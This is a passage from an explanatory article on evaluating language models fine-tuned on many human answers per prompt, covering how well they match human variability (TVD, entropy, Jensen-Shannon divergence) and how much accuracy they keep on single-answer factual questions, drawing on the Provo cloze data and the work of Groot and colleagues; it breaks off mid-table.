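# Matching human variability and keeping accuracy on single-answer questions in fine-tuned language models

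## Human variability, single-answer questions and fine-tuning

Human variability is the range of answers that different people give to the same prompt and how often they give each one. A language model, which writes text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, can learn to vary its answers in similar proportions through fine-tuning, or further training, on many people's answers. A single-answer question has only one correct answer, and training a model to vary can make it less likely to give that answer. Anyone who fine-tunes or evaluates such a model therefore has to measure both how closely it matches human variability and how accurate it is on single-answer questions.

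Two prompts show the contrast between human variability and single-answer questions. The first, "There are now rumblings that", begins a sentence in the Provo Corpus, a collection of 55 short English passages in which about 40 people guessed each next word from the words before it. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) lists 35 guesses for the word that follows. Six people wrote "are", four "can", three "sound" and three "shake". Eleven words, including "people", "suggest" and "tumble", came from one person each. None of the listed guesses was "Apple", the word that comes next in the passage, as *Language models outperform cloze predictability in a cognitive model of reading* (Lopes Rego, Snell and Meeter, 2024) shows. The second prompt, "the organelle responsible for atp production and storage is the", is a test item that Groot and colleagues adapted from a set of factual questions.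 ATP is the molecule that carries energy inside cells, and the reference answer is "mitochondrion".

Over many draws, a model that matched the readers would answer the rumblings prompt with "are" about one time in six and with "tumble" about one time in 35. If it always answered "are", it would reproduce the readers' most common guess but none of their others. It should answer the ATP prompt with "mitochondrion" almost every time. Groot and colleagues gave their instruction-following model both prompts with the same instruction, to return one plausible next word, so only the content of the sentence indicates whether the answer should vary.

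### From probabilities to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. If a word consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of their probabilities. For example, if a model gives "mito" a probability of 0.8 and "chondrion" a probability of 0.9 after it, the whole word has a probability of 0.72.

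The software can pick tokens greedily, always taking the most probable one, or it can sample them at random according to their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "mitochondrion", a probability of 0.6, "nucleus" 0.3 and "ribosome" 0.1. Greedy picking is then right every time, while sampling is right about six times in ten. But greedy picking also returns the same word every time for the rumblings prompt, so the model's answers don't vary. Varied answers therefore require sampling, which sometimes picks wrong answers if the model gives them any probability.

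Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the three probabilities in the example become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Close to zero, sampling turns into greedy picking. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so temperature cannot correct a model that ranks words differently from people. It also affects all prompts alike unless someone adjusts it for each prompt, so flattening the distribution enough to add words to the rumblings prompt also adds draws of "nucleus" to the ATP prompt.

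Changing the temperature may have no effect on hosted models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested temperature 0 from 105 models through a commercial gateway, and 47 of them gave answers as varied as before.

### Pre-training, instruction tuning and low-rank adapters

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text. At each position the training procedure raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explain why the result should resemble a crowd. The text has many authors, and a short context seldom reveals which of them is writing, so the best prediction averages over the candidates:

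p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the speaker's unstated condition, including beliefs, mood and goals. When c gives little information about z, many speakers remain possible, so the predicted utterances vary widely.

Instruction tuning trains a pre-trained model to behave as an assistant, using instructions paired with good responses and often rewards for preferred outputs. Developers want an assistant to be consistent, and Kang and colleagues argue that tuning for consistency fixes the personality part of z to a single voice. They compared models before and after instruction tuning. Human dialogue was about as predictable to the pre-trained models as their own output, but much less predictable to the tuned models than their own output, which was very predictable to them.

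Parikh's census shows the effect on answers. When asked to name a tree in one word, the 105 models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of people gave it as their first answer. Across 20 such categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of model answers and 36% of human answers. The comparison is loose because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh counted only the first. Still, the gap is large, and it remains when each model counts only once.

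Parikh also followed an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training stages. The entropy of its answers (a measure of spread, zero when one answer has all the probability) fell from 3.19 bits after pre-training to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses. Two later stages lowered it only to 1.09. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer at all, because a pre-trained model often just continues the text. The pre-trained version already ranked the models' usual answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, the same share as after supervised fine-tuning. The tuning seems to have concentrated probability on answers that already ranked high.

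The variety of a model's wording is a poor measure of the variety of its answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that instruction tuning generally lowered the entropy of the chosen answer, but made the vocabulary of the accompanying explanations more varied in some models and less varied in others.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Two kinds are instruction tuning and multi-label fine-tuning, which uses many human answers per prompt and weights each by how often people gave it. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in pre-training, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them frozen and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product BA to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With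 a rank of 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W.

The adapter mainly saves memory, and an operator can detach it to get the original model back. But while it is attached, it affects answers to factual questions as well as to the prompts it was meant for.

### Valid alternatives, opinions and mistakes

People give different answers to the same prompt for at least three reasons: several answers may be valid, people may hold different opinions (for instance, on whether a comment is offensive), or some people may be wrong. Answer counts look much the same in each case, so a model trained on them gets no separate signal about which reason applies.

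Researchers who collect human labels make similar distinctions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer, from subjectivity, where the answer depends on personal values or beliefs, and from errors, where the labeller did not follow the instructions. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reserve the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement and exclude misread instructions and wrong clicks. Human variability, meaning the spread of all the answers people give, also includes these mistakes.

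The share of variation that comes from mistakes depends on the task. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared model responses. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those were due purely to annotation error. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) breaks down 300 labels for how two pieces of text relate, attributing 31% to inherent ambiguity and 11% to annotation error. These figures come from judgement tasks, whereas on the ATP question all the variation between biological terms would be error.

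Some of the variation comes from individual people answering the same question inconsistently. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on disagreement, report that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. They distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict, from random variation, which it cannot.

A model that perfectly matches a group's answers also reproduces the group's mistakes. If 70% of the group answers a factual question correctly, the model is right in 70% of its draws, and any improvement in accuracy makes the match worse. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated respondents answered a question about compound interest correctly more often than real people do. Those anchored in survey data made somewhat more mistakes than those given only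 demographics, including the common one of applying simple interest, but they were still right unrealistically often. They also failed to reproduce people's "don't know" answers and counter-intuitive errors. This behaviour is a defect in survey research but would be a success in a tutoring system, so whoever assembles the training data has to decide whether to include wrong answers.

### Who needs a model that varies

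Survey researchers want simulated respondents so they can test a questionnaire or supplement a small sample. Assistants prompted to play people with given demographics tend to give answers that vary too little. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in real ones. On one survey, the spread of a GPT model's answers within each party was less than half the human level. The literature review in *The Average Patient* (2026) also describes models reproducing some group averages but giving less varied answers than real respondents.

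Fine-tuning on real answers is one remedy. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes fine-tuning on either past answers to the target survey or a separate collection of 3,229 questions with the answer distributions of 22 population groups. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on responses to two large American surveys and sampled at temperature 0.6 to permit variation, though a temperature below 1 also narrows the spread of answers the model has learned.

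Developers need simulated users to test assistants. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations. When this model played the user in coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o, as the assistant, succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 74.6% when a prompted assistant played the user. The prompted assistant was an easier user and so overstated GPT-4o's performance. Training also produced a closer fit to real users when it started from a pre-trained model rather than an instruction-tuned one.

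Such simulators can improve an assistant as well as test it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a simulator tuned on real user messages won 58.1% of comparisons with the initial assistant, as judged by human users.

Psycholinguists measure how predictable a word is by its cloze probability, the share of people who supply it as the next word. They would like models to stand in for costly experiments, but the models don't always need to match human answers closely. When Lopes Rego and colleagues simulated eye movements in reading, probabilities from the language model LLaMA gave a better fit than the cloze answers did. Nair and Oh, in *Clozing the Gap*, likewise find that model probabilities predict processing effort better, partly because a few dozen human answers give only a coarse estimate of a word's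 probability. Matching human answers matters more when researchers are studying what people produce. Groot and colleagues suggest a further use, generating synthetic annotations where human ones are scarce.

Most of these uses still involve facts. A simulated user can word a coding problem clumsily but has to state it correctly, or the test measures nothing. A model that generates synthetic data may have to label opinions in one item and chemical elements in the next. A simulated user should also sometimes withhold what it knows. Naous and colleagues count it as a failure when their model asks a quiz question and then supplies the answer itself.

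### Where the question came from

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, measured how far models were from reproducing readers' guesses. For each Provo context, they compared the distribution of human guesses with a distribution estimated from sampled model answers. They used total variation distance (TVD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. To see how closely a model could match the human guesses, they also split those guesses in two and compared the halves.

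| Compared with readers' guesses | Average TVD |
|---|---|
| Another group of readers | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, a small pre-trained model | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 at temperature 0.5 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on Provo passages | 0.66 |
| BLOOM, a pre-trained model with 176 billion weights | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.82 |

The human figure is well above zero partly because each half had only about 20 guesses per context, and small samples differ by chance. To gauge GPT-2's gap from humans, Ilia and Aziz replaced the model's distributions with human ones in a growing share of contexts, and the results resembled the human comparison only after they had replaced about 60%. GPT-2 did worst where readers disagreed most, and much better where grammar left few options.

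ChatGPT's result fits the idea that assistant training narrows answers, but it doesn't show that this training was the cause. Unlike the other models, ChatGPT was also asked for a "plausible continuation" and tested on a smaller random subset of the contexts. Parikh's stage-by-stage measurements are better evidence about the cause.

Pre-trained models can have the opposite problem, varying more than people do. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, tested models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 3,085 sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 human answers. Larger models ranked the human answers better, but even the best model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people had supplied. Adding variability to such a model would make it match people less closely.

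Ilia and Aziz suspected that models match human variability poorly because of their training data. Most contexts in a corpus occur only once, so a model rarely sees the other continuations that writers might have chosen. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Provo's own passages, again with one continuation per context, had not helped, which suggests that the problem was not just a mismatch of subject or style. Groot and colleagues then trained two models on all the readers' guesses. Both models matched the readers' variability more closely, but the instruction-tuned one answered single-answer questions correctly far less often.

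## Choosing test questions and measures

The size of the loss that Groot and colleagues found depends on which prompts they counted as single-answer questions, which strings they accepted as correct and which models they compared. An evaluator should settle these choices before training starts, because it is easy to pick the measure that most favors the new model afterwards.

### Which prompts have one answer

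The test set needs some prompts on which answers should vary and others on which they should not, and the two groups need separate scores. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) splits test items this way, by whether the annotators disagreed. For factual questions, though, agreement is a poor criterion because many people may share a mistake, so whether such a question has one answer must be judged from the facts.

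*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to study how much factual knowledge models hold. The researchers chose these relations to get single, unambiguous answers that are hard to guess. Hard-to-guess answers matter because a model that answers yes/no questions at random is still right half the time, so its accuracy cannot fall far even if it loses everything it knew.

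Turning a question into a sentence to complete can add valid answers. One of Groot and colleagues' items is "The first country to invade poland in ww2 was", with the reference answer "Germany". The original question has one answer, but "Nazi" is also a reasonable next word. A simple check is to ask a few people who know the fact to complete the sentence, and to reword it if their answers differ.

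### Telling errors from disagreement

When people label or judge something, there may be no outside fact to check their answers against. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated errors from legitimate disagreement by asking annotators to reconsider their own reasons. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral) given a premise. Four annotators labelled 500 items, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators read all the explanations for each item, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it stood by their own explanation.

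For example, in one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own explanations, so neutral was the only label kept as valid. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction, so that label would have counted as valid under a rule based on peers' judgements.

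In the first round, items averaged 1.76 different labels each. Removing errors lowered this to 1.50, so about 15% of the labels were errors and much disagreement remained. Requiring approval from a majority of peers would have lowered it to 1.28. Neither rule is perfect. An annotator may still believe a mistaken label is right, or may abandon a defensible reading after seeing three other opinions.

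The procedure took each annotator about 41 hours. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had language models write and check the explanations instead. The models wrote explanations supporting nearly every possible label, so the checking step was essential. Removing the errors the models found improved later fine-tuning more than removing those the annotators found.

Disagreement that is not error can come from the difficulty of items or from stable differences between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model to the VariErr data to separate the two. If the stable differences are large, another group of people would give a different distribution of answers, so the evaluator has to recruit people who resemble the population of interest.

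An evaluator who has identified the errors in the human answers can score the model against those answers twice, once with the errors and once without. If fine-tuning improves the match only when the errors are included, the model has mainly learned people's mistakes.

### Which answers count as correct

Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is the same string as the reference. The reference for the ATP question is "mitochondrion", so "mitochondria" counts as wrong, even though it is the plural of the same word and shows the same knowledge. Suppose a model gives "mitochondrion" a probability of 0.5, "mitochondria" 0.4 and "nucleus" 0.1. Its expected accuracy is 50% by exact match, but 90% if the plural also counts. If fine-tuning then shifts probability from the singular to the plural, exact match shows a loss of accuracy even though only the form of the word has changed.

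The reference answer can be wrong. Groot and colleagues print three randomly chosen items from their set of 55, and one of them gives the name of Darth Vader's star destroyer as "Devastor". The ship in the first film is the *Devastator*, so a model that spells it correctly scores zero. The item also lacks a single answer, because a fan might name the *Executor*, Vader's ship in the next film.

Evaluators usually normalise the model's answer and the reference before comparing them. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how well models understand long documents, uses the standard steps of converting to lower case, removing articles and punctuation, and collapsing extra spaces. These steps turn "The mitochondrion." into "mitochondrion" but leave "mitochondria" unchanged, so the two still don't match. For this reason, *MUDDLE*'s main score comes from a language model that judges each answer against the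 reference.

Strict matching can greatly understate a model's accuracy. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that more than half of the failures under string matching were answers with the same meaning as the reference. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, collected human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with those verdicts, compared with 0.85 for the best judge model. On one set of questions, a model scored 7.1% by exact match, while the same judge accepted 84.6% of its answers. The rejected answers often differed only trivially from the reference, such as "93.5%" instead of "93.5".

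This is a particular problem when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because training can change how the model phrases its answers. A model trained on single-word answers may stop adding explanations, and its exact-match score may rise even though its answers are no more accurate. The evaluator should therefore list the accepted forms of each answer before training, normalise the strings, and send only the remaining mismatches to a judge. Ho and colleagues likewise suggest using the judge only where exact match fails. Judges make mistakes, especially on answers such as job titles, so a person should read a sample of the verdicts.

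### Measures of human variability

Measuring a model's variability requires many answers to each prompt. They should be sampled at temperature 1, with settings such as top-k turned off, because those settings discard less probable words, including many of the rare answers that people give. For each answer, Ilia and Aziz generated enough tokens to contain a whole word, joined them and kept the first complete word. They drew 1,000 answers per prompt from GPT-2. For larger models they drew 40, after testing how much smaller samples changed the results.

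Total variation distance (TVD) compares the two sets of answers. If p(w) is the share of people who gave answer w and q(w) is its share of the model's draws, then

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

where the sum covers every answer that either people or the model gave. Suppose people gave three answers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's shares are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, so the TVD is 0.4. This means that 40% of the model's probability would have to move to other answers to produce a perfect match.

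TVD does not show whether a model varies too little or too much. The model in the example varies too little, but a model with shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 that put the remaining 0.4 on words nobody gave would also have a TVD of 0.4. TVD also counts a near-synonym as a different answer, so Ilia and Aziz repeated their comparison with words grouped by meaning and by part of speech, and found similar patterns.

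Another common measure starts from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)]

KL is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people gave, as in the example. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms and equals 0.18 in the example. With natural logarithms, it would be 0.12. It is harder to interpret than TVD, and authors report it in different forms. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which reports accuracy against the majority label alongside TVD, uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. This is usually the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.42 here. JSD can mean either the divergence or the distance, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both state the formula.

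Entropy measures the spread of one distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

The entropy is 1.49 bits for the people in the example and 0.47 bits for the model. Subtracting the human figure from the model's gives −1.02, which is negative because the model varies too little. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) averages the absolute value of this difference over prompts, so that prompts with too much spread do not cancel out those with too little. The absolute value doesn't show whether the model varies too much or too little, so it makes sense to report the signed average as well.

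Entropy does not depend on which answers a model gives. If the model had shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its entropy would equal the human figure even though its most common answer would be the one people gave least often. For longer texts, where two answers are rarely identical, *What Comes Next?* (2023) uses a similar signed measure, the average distance between pairs of model outputs minus the average distance between pairs of human ones.

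If the answers are points on a numerical scale, evaluators can use the ratio of standard deviations:

σ_r = σ_model / σ_human

A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are too close together. If the three answers in the example were points 1, 2 and 3 on a scale, the standard deviations would be 0.78 for people and 0.30 for the model, giving a ratio of 0.38. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, notes that at a ratio of 0.50 the model's answers have only a quarter of the variance of people's answers, because variance is the square of the standard deviation.

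The ratio does not show whether the model's answers match people's. If people split evenly among 1, 2 and 3 and the model among 3, 4 and 5, the ratio is 1 but the TVD is 0.67. The ratio is also undefined when everyone agrees. Ziaei therefore reports it with the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move to make the distributions match by how far it has to move. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in a competition on predicting annotators' disagreement, also uses the Wasserstein distance for rating scales. On such a scale, answering 4 when people answer 5 is a smaller error than answering 1, but TVD counts both errors equally.

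Ziaei's main results measure how the model's answers vary across descriptions of different survey respondents, not across repeated draws. The study gave the model each description and took its most probable answer. Accuracy there means predicting an individual's opinion, which is different from accuracy on single-answer questions. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, even though the answers would not vary between respondents.

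Some applications need many different valid answers but don't need them in human proportions. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, measure this coverage separately by drawing 100 answers and counting the different valid ones. A model that gave each of the 19 different words listed for the rumblings prompt equally often would cover them all, but its TVD from the readers' guesses would be 0.26.

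### Whether the model varies on the right prompts

A model can score better on average just by becoming less certain on every item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this on natural language inference items with 100 human labels each. One model learned from all the labels, while others learned from the majority label with label smoothing, which spreads a fixed share of the probability equally across the possible labels on every item.

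Smoothing lowered the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, about halfway to the 0.136 of the model trained on all the labels. But it did not help the model identify the items people disagreed about, which Kohli measured as the correlation across items between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of the human labels. This correlation was 0.49 without smoothing, no higher with any amount of smoothing, and 0.64 with all the labels. A model that has to vary its answers on some prompts and answer consistently on others needs a high correlation, so this measure belongs alongside average TVD.

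Expected calibration error (ECE) is less suitable for questions on which people disagree. It compares the probability of a model's top answer with how often that answer is correct. If 62% of people choose entailment, a model that gives it a probability of 0.62 matches them exactly. But as Kohli points out, the model looks underconfident if the majority label is treated as the only correct answer. Ilia and Aziz found that most models appeared better calibrated than people by this measure. ECE is still useful for single-answer questions, where the top answer should be correct as often as its probability implies.

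### The noise floor

Even a perfect model would not have a TVD of 0, because small samples differ by chance. Suppose half of a population would answer "yes" and half "no". If we draw two groups of 20 people from it, one might split 11 to 9 and the other 8 to 12, which gives a TVD of 0.15. Over many such pairs, the average TVD is about 0.125. The average falls to about 0.09 with 40 people in each group, and it rises when there are more possible answers. With ten equally common answers and groups of 20, it is about 0.37.

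A TVD is therefore hard to interpret without a human baseline, such as Ilia and Aziz's comparison between two halves of the readers, preferably averaged over several random splits. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares labels for speeches and reports a TVD of 0.45 between groups of people, 0.57 to 0.59 between individual models and people, and 0.75 for randomised labels. The models were more than halfway from random to human, although their TVD alone would look poor on a scale from 0 to 1.

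A perfect model would score better than the split-half human baseline, because the baseline compares smaller groups, which are noisier. Groot and colleagues compared each model's 40 draws with all the readers, about 40 per prompt, but split the readers into two groups of about 20 for the baseline. For a fair comparison, the evaluator can draw only 20 answers from the model and compare them with one half of the readers.

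The number of people needed per item depends on the measure. When Kohli trained models on smaller samples of the 100 labels, about ten labels per item gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, but the entropy correlation needed 20 to 50. The test should use people and prompts that were not in the training data. Kohli checked the results by training on 80 annotators and testing on the other 20. Groot and colleagues kept whole passages out of training because successive prompts from one passage share most of their words.

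### Sampled and greedy accuracy

Sampled accuracy, or the hit rate, is the share of randomly drawn answers that are correct. For one question, it estimates the total probability the model assigns to all accepted answers. Greedy accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly when the model always gives its most probable output.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "mitochondrion", and a model gives it a probability of 0.40, "nucleus" 0.35 and "ribosome" 0.25. The model's greedy accuracy on this question is 100% and its sampled accuracy is 40%. If further training moves 0.06 from "mitochondrion" to "nucleus", greedy accuracy drops to zero while sampled accuracy drops only to 34%. Greedy accuracy can also stay the same while sampled accuracy falls sharply. If training had lowered the probability of "mitochondrion" from 0.95 to the 0.40 in this example, sampled accuracy would have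 fallen from 95% to 40% and greedy accuracy would have stayed at 100%.

The choice between greedy and sampled accuracy can change which model looks better. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 9B had a greedy accuracy of 22.7% and Llama 3 8B had 22.1%. With one random draw per question, Gemma fell to 11.3% and Llama only to 16.4%. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) also finds that greedy output scores higher than the average of several samples on most benchmarks, and that the ranking of models sometimes differs between the two measures.

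Reporting both sampled and greedy accuracy helps to identify the problem. If only sampled accuracy falls, the correct answers mostly still rank first, and lowering the temperature may recover much of the loss. If greedy accuracy also falls, some wrong answers now rank above the correct ones, and changing the temperature won't reverse that order.

Greedy accuracy can slightly understate how often the correct answer ranks first, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and can miss the most probable full answer. Suppose one first token has a probability of 0.5 and leads to two answers with 0.25 each, while another has 0.4 and leads to only one answer. Greedy decoding picks the first token and misses the answer with 0.4. Gekhman and colleagues raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 22.3% by drawing 1,000 answers and choosing the one with the highest overall probability.

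Both figures are needed in two prompt formats, the one used in training, such as "Return one plausible next word", and an ordinary question, such as Groot and colleagues' "Answer the following question with one word only". If accuracy falls only in the trained format, this suggests the model has learned to vary whenever it sees that instruction. A fall in both suggests a broader change, which would affect users who never ask for varied answers. The wording should also suit each model. Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats with each instruction-tuned model and reported the best, so that an unfamiliar format would not lower its score.

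The number of questions limits how precise an evaluator's measurements can be. With 55 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error from the choice of questions can be as large as 6.6 percentage points. Drawing 40 answers to each question doesn't reduce this error, because the 2,200 answers still cover only 55 facts. About 600 questions would reduce that maximum to 2 points. *MUDDLE* compares models question by question, which also helps because it removes differences in question difficulty from the comparison.

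### Control runs

Any further training can change a model, so a lower score after multi-label fine-tuning may not come from the variety of answers. The evaluator needs other runs for comparison.

| Run | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Untouched model | The total effect of fine-tuning |
| One-label training on the same texts, using the original next word | The effect of the texts, the prompt format and further training |
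| Majority-label training, using people's most common answer | The effect of learning people's preferences without their variety |
| Multi-label training with the same number of updates | The effect of the variety itself |

Groot and colleagues trained a majority-label model and measured its TVD but did not test it on the factual questions. Their accuracy results therefore cannot separate the effect of varied answers from that of training on people's guesses.

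Training on every human answer to a prompt instead of just one can also increase the number of updates, or adjustments to the model's weights. For their instruction-tuned model, Groot and colleagues made one training example from each human answer, so each prompt appeared about 40 times. They trained on roughly 1,900 prompts, in batches of 32, and went through the data four times. This gives about 9,700 updates with all the answers and about 240 with one answer per prompt, and they do not report correcting for the difference. Their GPT-2 runs avoid this difference because the training calculation combines all the answers to a prompt in one step.

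The evaluator can repeat the single-answer examples until both models have had the same number of updates, but the one-label model may then start to memorise its examples. By saving both models at regular intervals and testing each saved version, the evaluator can compare their accuracy at equal numbers of updates and at equal TVD.

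## Training on many human answers per prompt and what it did to accuracy

Groot and colleagues tested whether learning to vary makes a model less accurate by training two models on readers' guesses of the next word and then asking them factual questions. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7.25 billion weights. After training on all the guesses, it matched the readers much more closely, but its accuracy on the factual questions fell from 59% to 13%. However, it lost most of its accuracy even when the researchers trained it on a single continuation per prompt, taken from the original text.

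Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020) had already trained an older type of language model on human guesses in *Cloze Distillation*, and reported potential improvements in predicting reading times and new human guesses. Groot and colleagues extended the approach to an assistant model and added the factual test.

### The readers and their guesses

The guesses come from the Provo Corpus, for which Luke and Christianson (2017) surveyed 470 students at Brigham Young University in Utah, whose average age was 21. The 55 passages come from online news, popular science magazines and old fiction, and average 50 words. Each student completed five passages online. The screen showed the first word of a passage with the instruction "Please type the word that you think will come next", then the first two words, and so on to the end. Students therefore saw the true next word after each guess. An average of 40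 students guessed each word, with a range of 19 to 43. Groot and colleagues count 2,687 contexts, which makes about 107,000 guesses.

A model tuned on these guesses learns the habits of students at one American university, which may differ from those of other English speakers. Groot and colleagues treat all the guesses for a context as draws from one distribution, and they acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify. Luke and Christianson also cleaned the data by correcting the spelling and keeping only the first word of contractions and longer answers. The guesses for the rumblings prompt include "ca", probably from "can't", and a model that matched the list perfectly would sometimes produce it.

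Most words in ordinary text are hard to guess. In an earlier paper on the same data, *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* (2016), Luke and Christianson report that on average 22% of students guessed the next word correctly. The students' most common guess was correct for about 30% of words. Only 11% of words were guessed by more than two-thirds of students.

These figures imply a limit on how closely a model can match human variability through ordinary training on the passages. If a model always gives the same word for a context, its TVD from the readers is 1 minus the share of readers who gave that word. A model that always produced the true next word would therefore have an average TVD of about 0.78, which is far from the readers' distribution.

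### One answer or many in the loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training data. In ordinary training, the loss for a context c is

L_Label = −log q(w* | c)

where w* is the word that comes next in the text and q(w* | c) is the probability the model gives it. The loss reaches zero only when w* has all the probability. For the rumblings prompt w* is "Apple", which no student guessed, so training on that prompt moves the model away from the students.

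Multi-label fine-tuning uses all the guesses:

L_Var = −Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c)

Here p(w | c) is the share of people who gave the word w. The published version of Groot and colleagues' paper lists all 39 guesses for the rumblings prompt. Seven students wrote "are", five "can" and four "sound", so these words have weights of 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10 in the sum. A word that only one student wrote has a weight of 0.03.

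L_Var equals the entropy of the human answers plus the KL divergence between the human and model distributions, KL(p‖q). The entropy depends only on the human answers, so the loss falls only when the model's distribution gets closer to the human one, and it is lowest when the two match. A training update raises the probability of "are" when it is below 0.18 and lowers it when it is above.

Suppose people give three answers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. With natural logarithms, L_Var is 1.59, and a perfect match would give 1.03. If the training data contained only the most common answer, the loss would be just 0.11, close to its minimum of 0, and further training would push the 0.9 towards 1, making the model's answers even less varied.

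L_Var does not require a model to vary its answers to factual questions. If everyone gives the same answer to a prompt, that answer's share is 1 and L_Var becomes the ordinary one-label loss. A data set with many such prompts would train the model to concentrate its probability on one answer for each of them. But Provo has few contexts on which nearly everyone agrees, so most of its examples train the model to spread probability over several words.

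People guess whole words, so q(w | c) is the product of the probabilities of the word's tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so a word of three tokens adds three terms to the loss, one for each token given those before it. Only words that somebody guessed contribute to the loss, so a synonym that nobody guessed gets no credit, even if it would have been just as natural. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) suggests instead a training objective that raises the probabilities of words with similar meanings together.

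Groot and colleagues trained GPT-2, a pre-trained model with 124 million weights, directly on L_Var. For Mistral, they kept the ordinary one-label loss and changed the data. They turned each guess into a training example with the instruction "Return one plausible next word for the following context", the context, and the guess as the response. The rumblings prompt yields 39 examples, seven of them with the response "are". If the model's weights are held fixed, the average one-label loss over these 39 examples equals L_Var.

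Standard fine-tuning software can run the second method without changes, but the method multiplies the number of weight updates.

The researchers used 80% of the passages for training, holding back a tenth of those for validation, and tested on the remaining 11 passages. They trained GPT-2 for three passes through the data in batches of 16. They trained Mistral for four passes in batches of 32, using a LoRA adapter of rank 8 and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times that of GPT-2. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

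### How closely the models matched the readers

The table shows the average TVD between each model and the readers on the test passages. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
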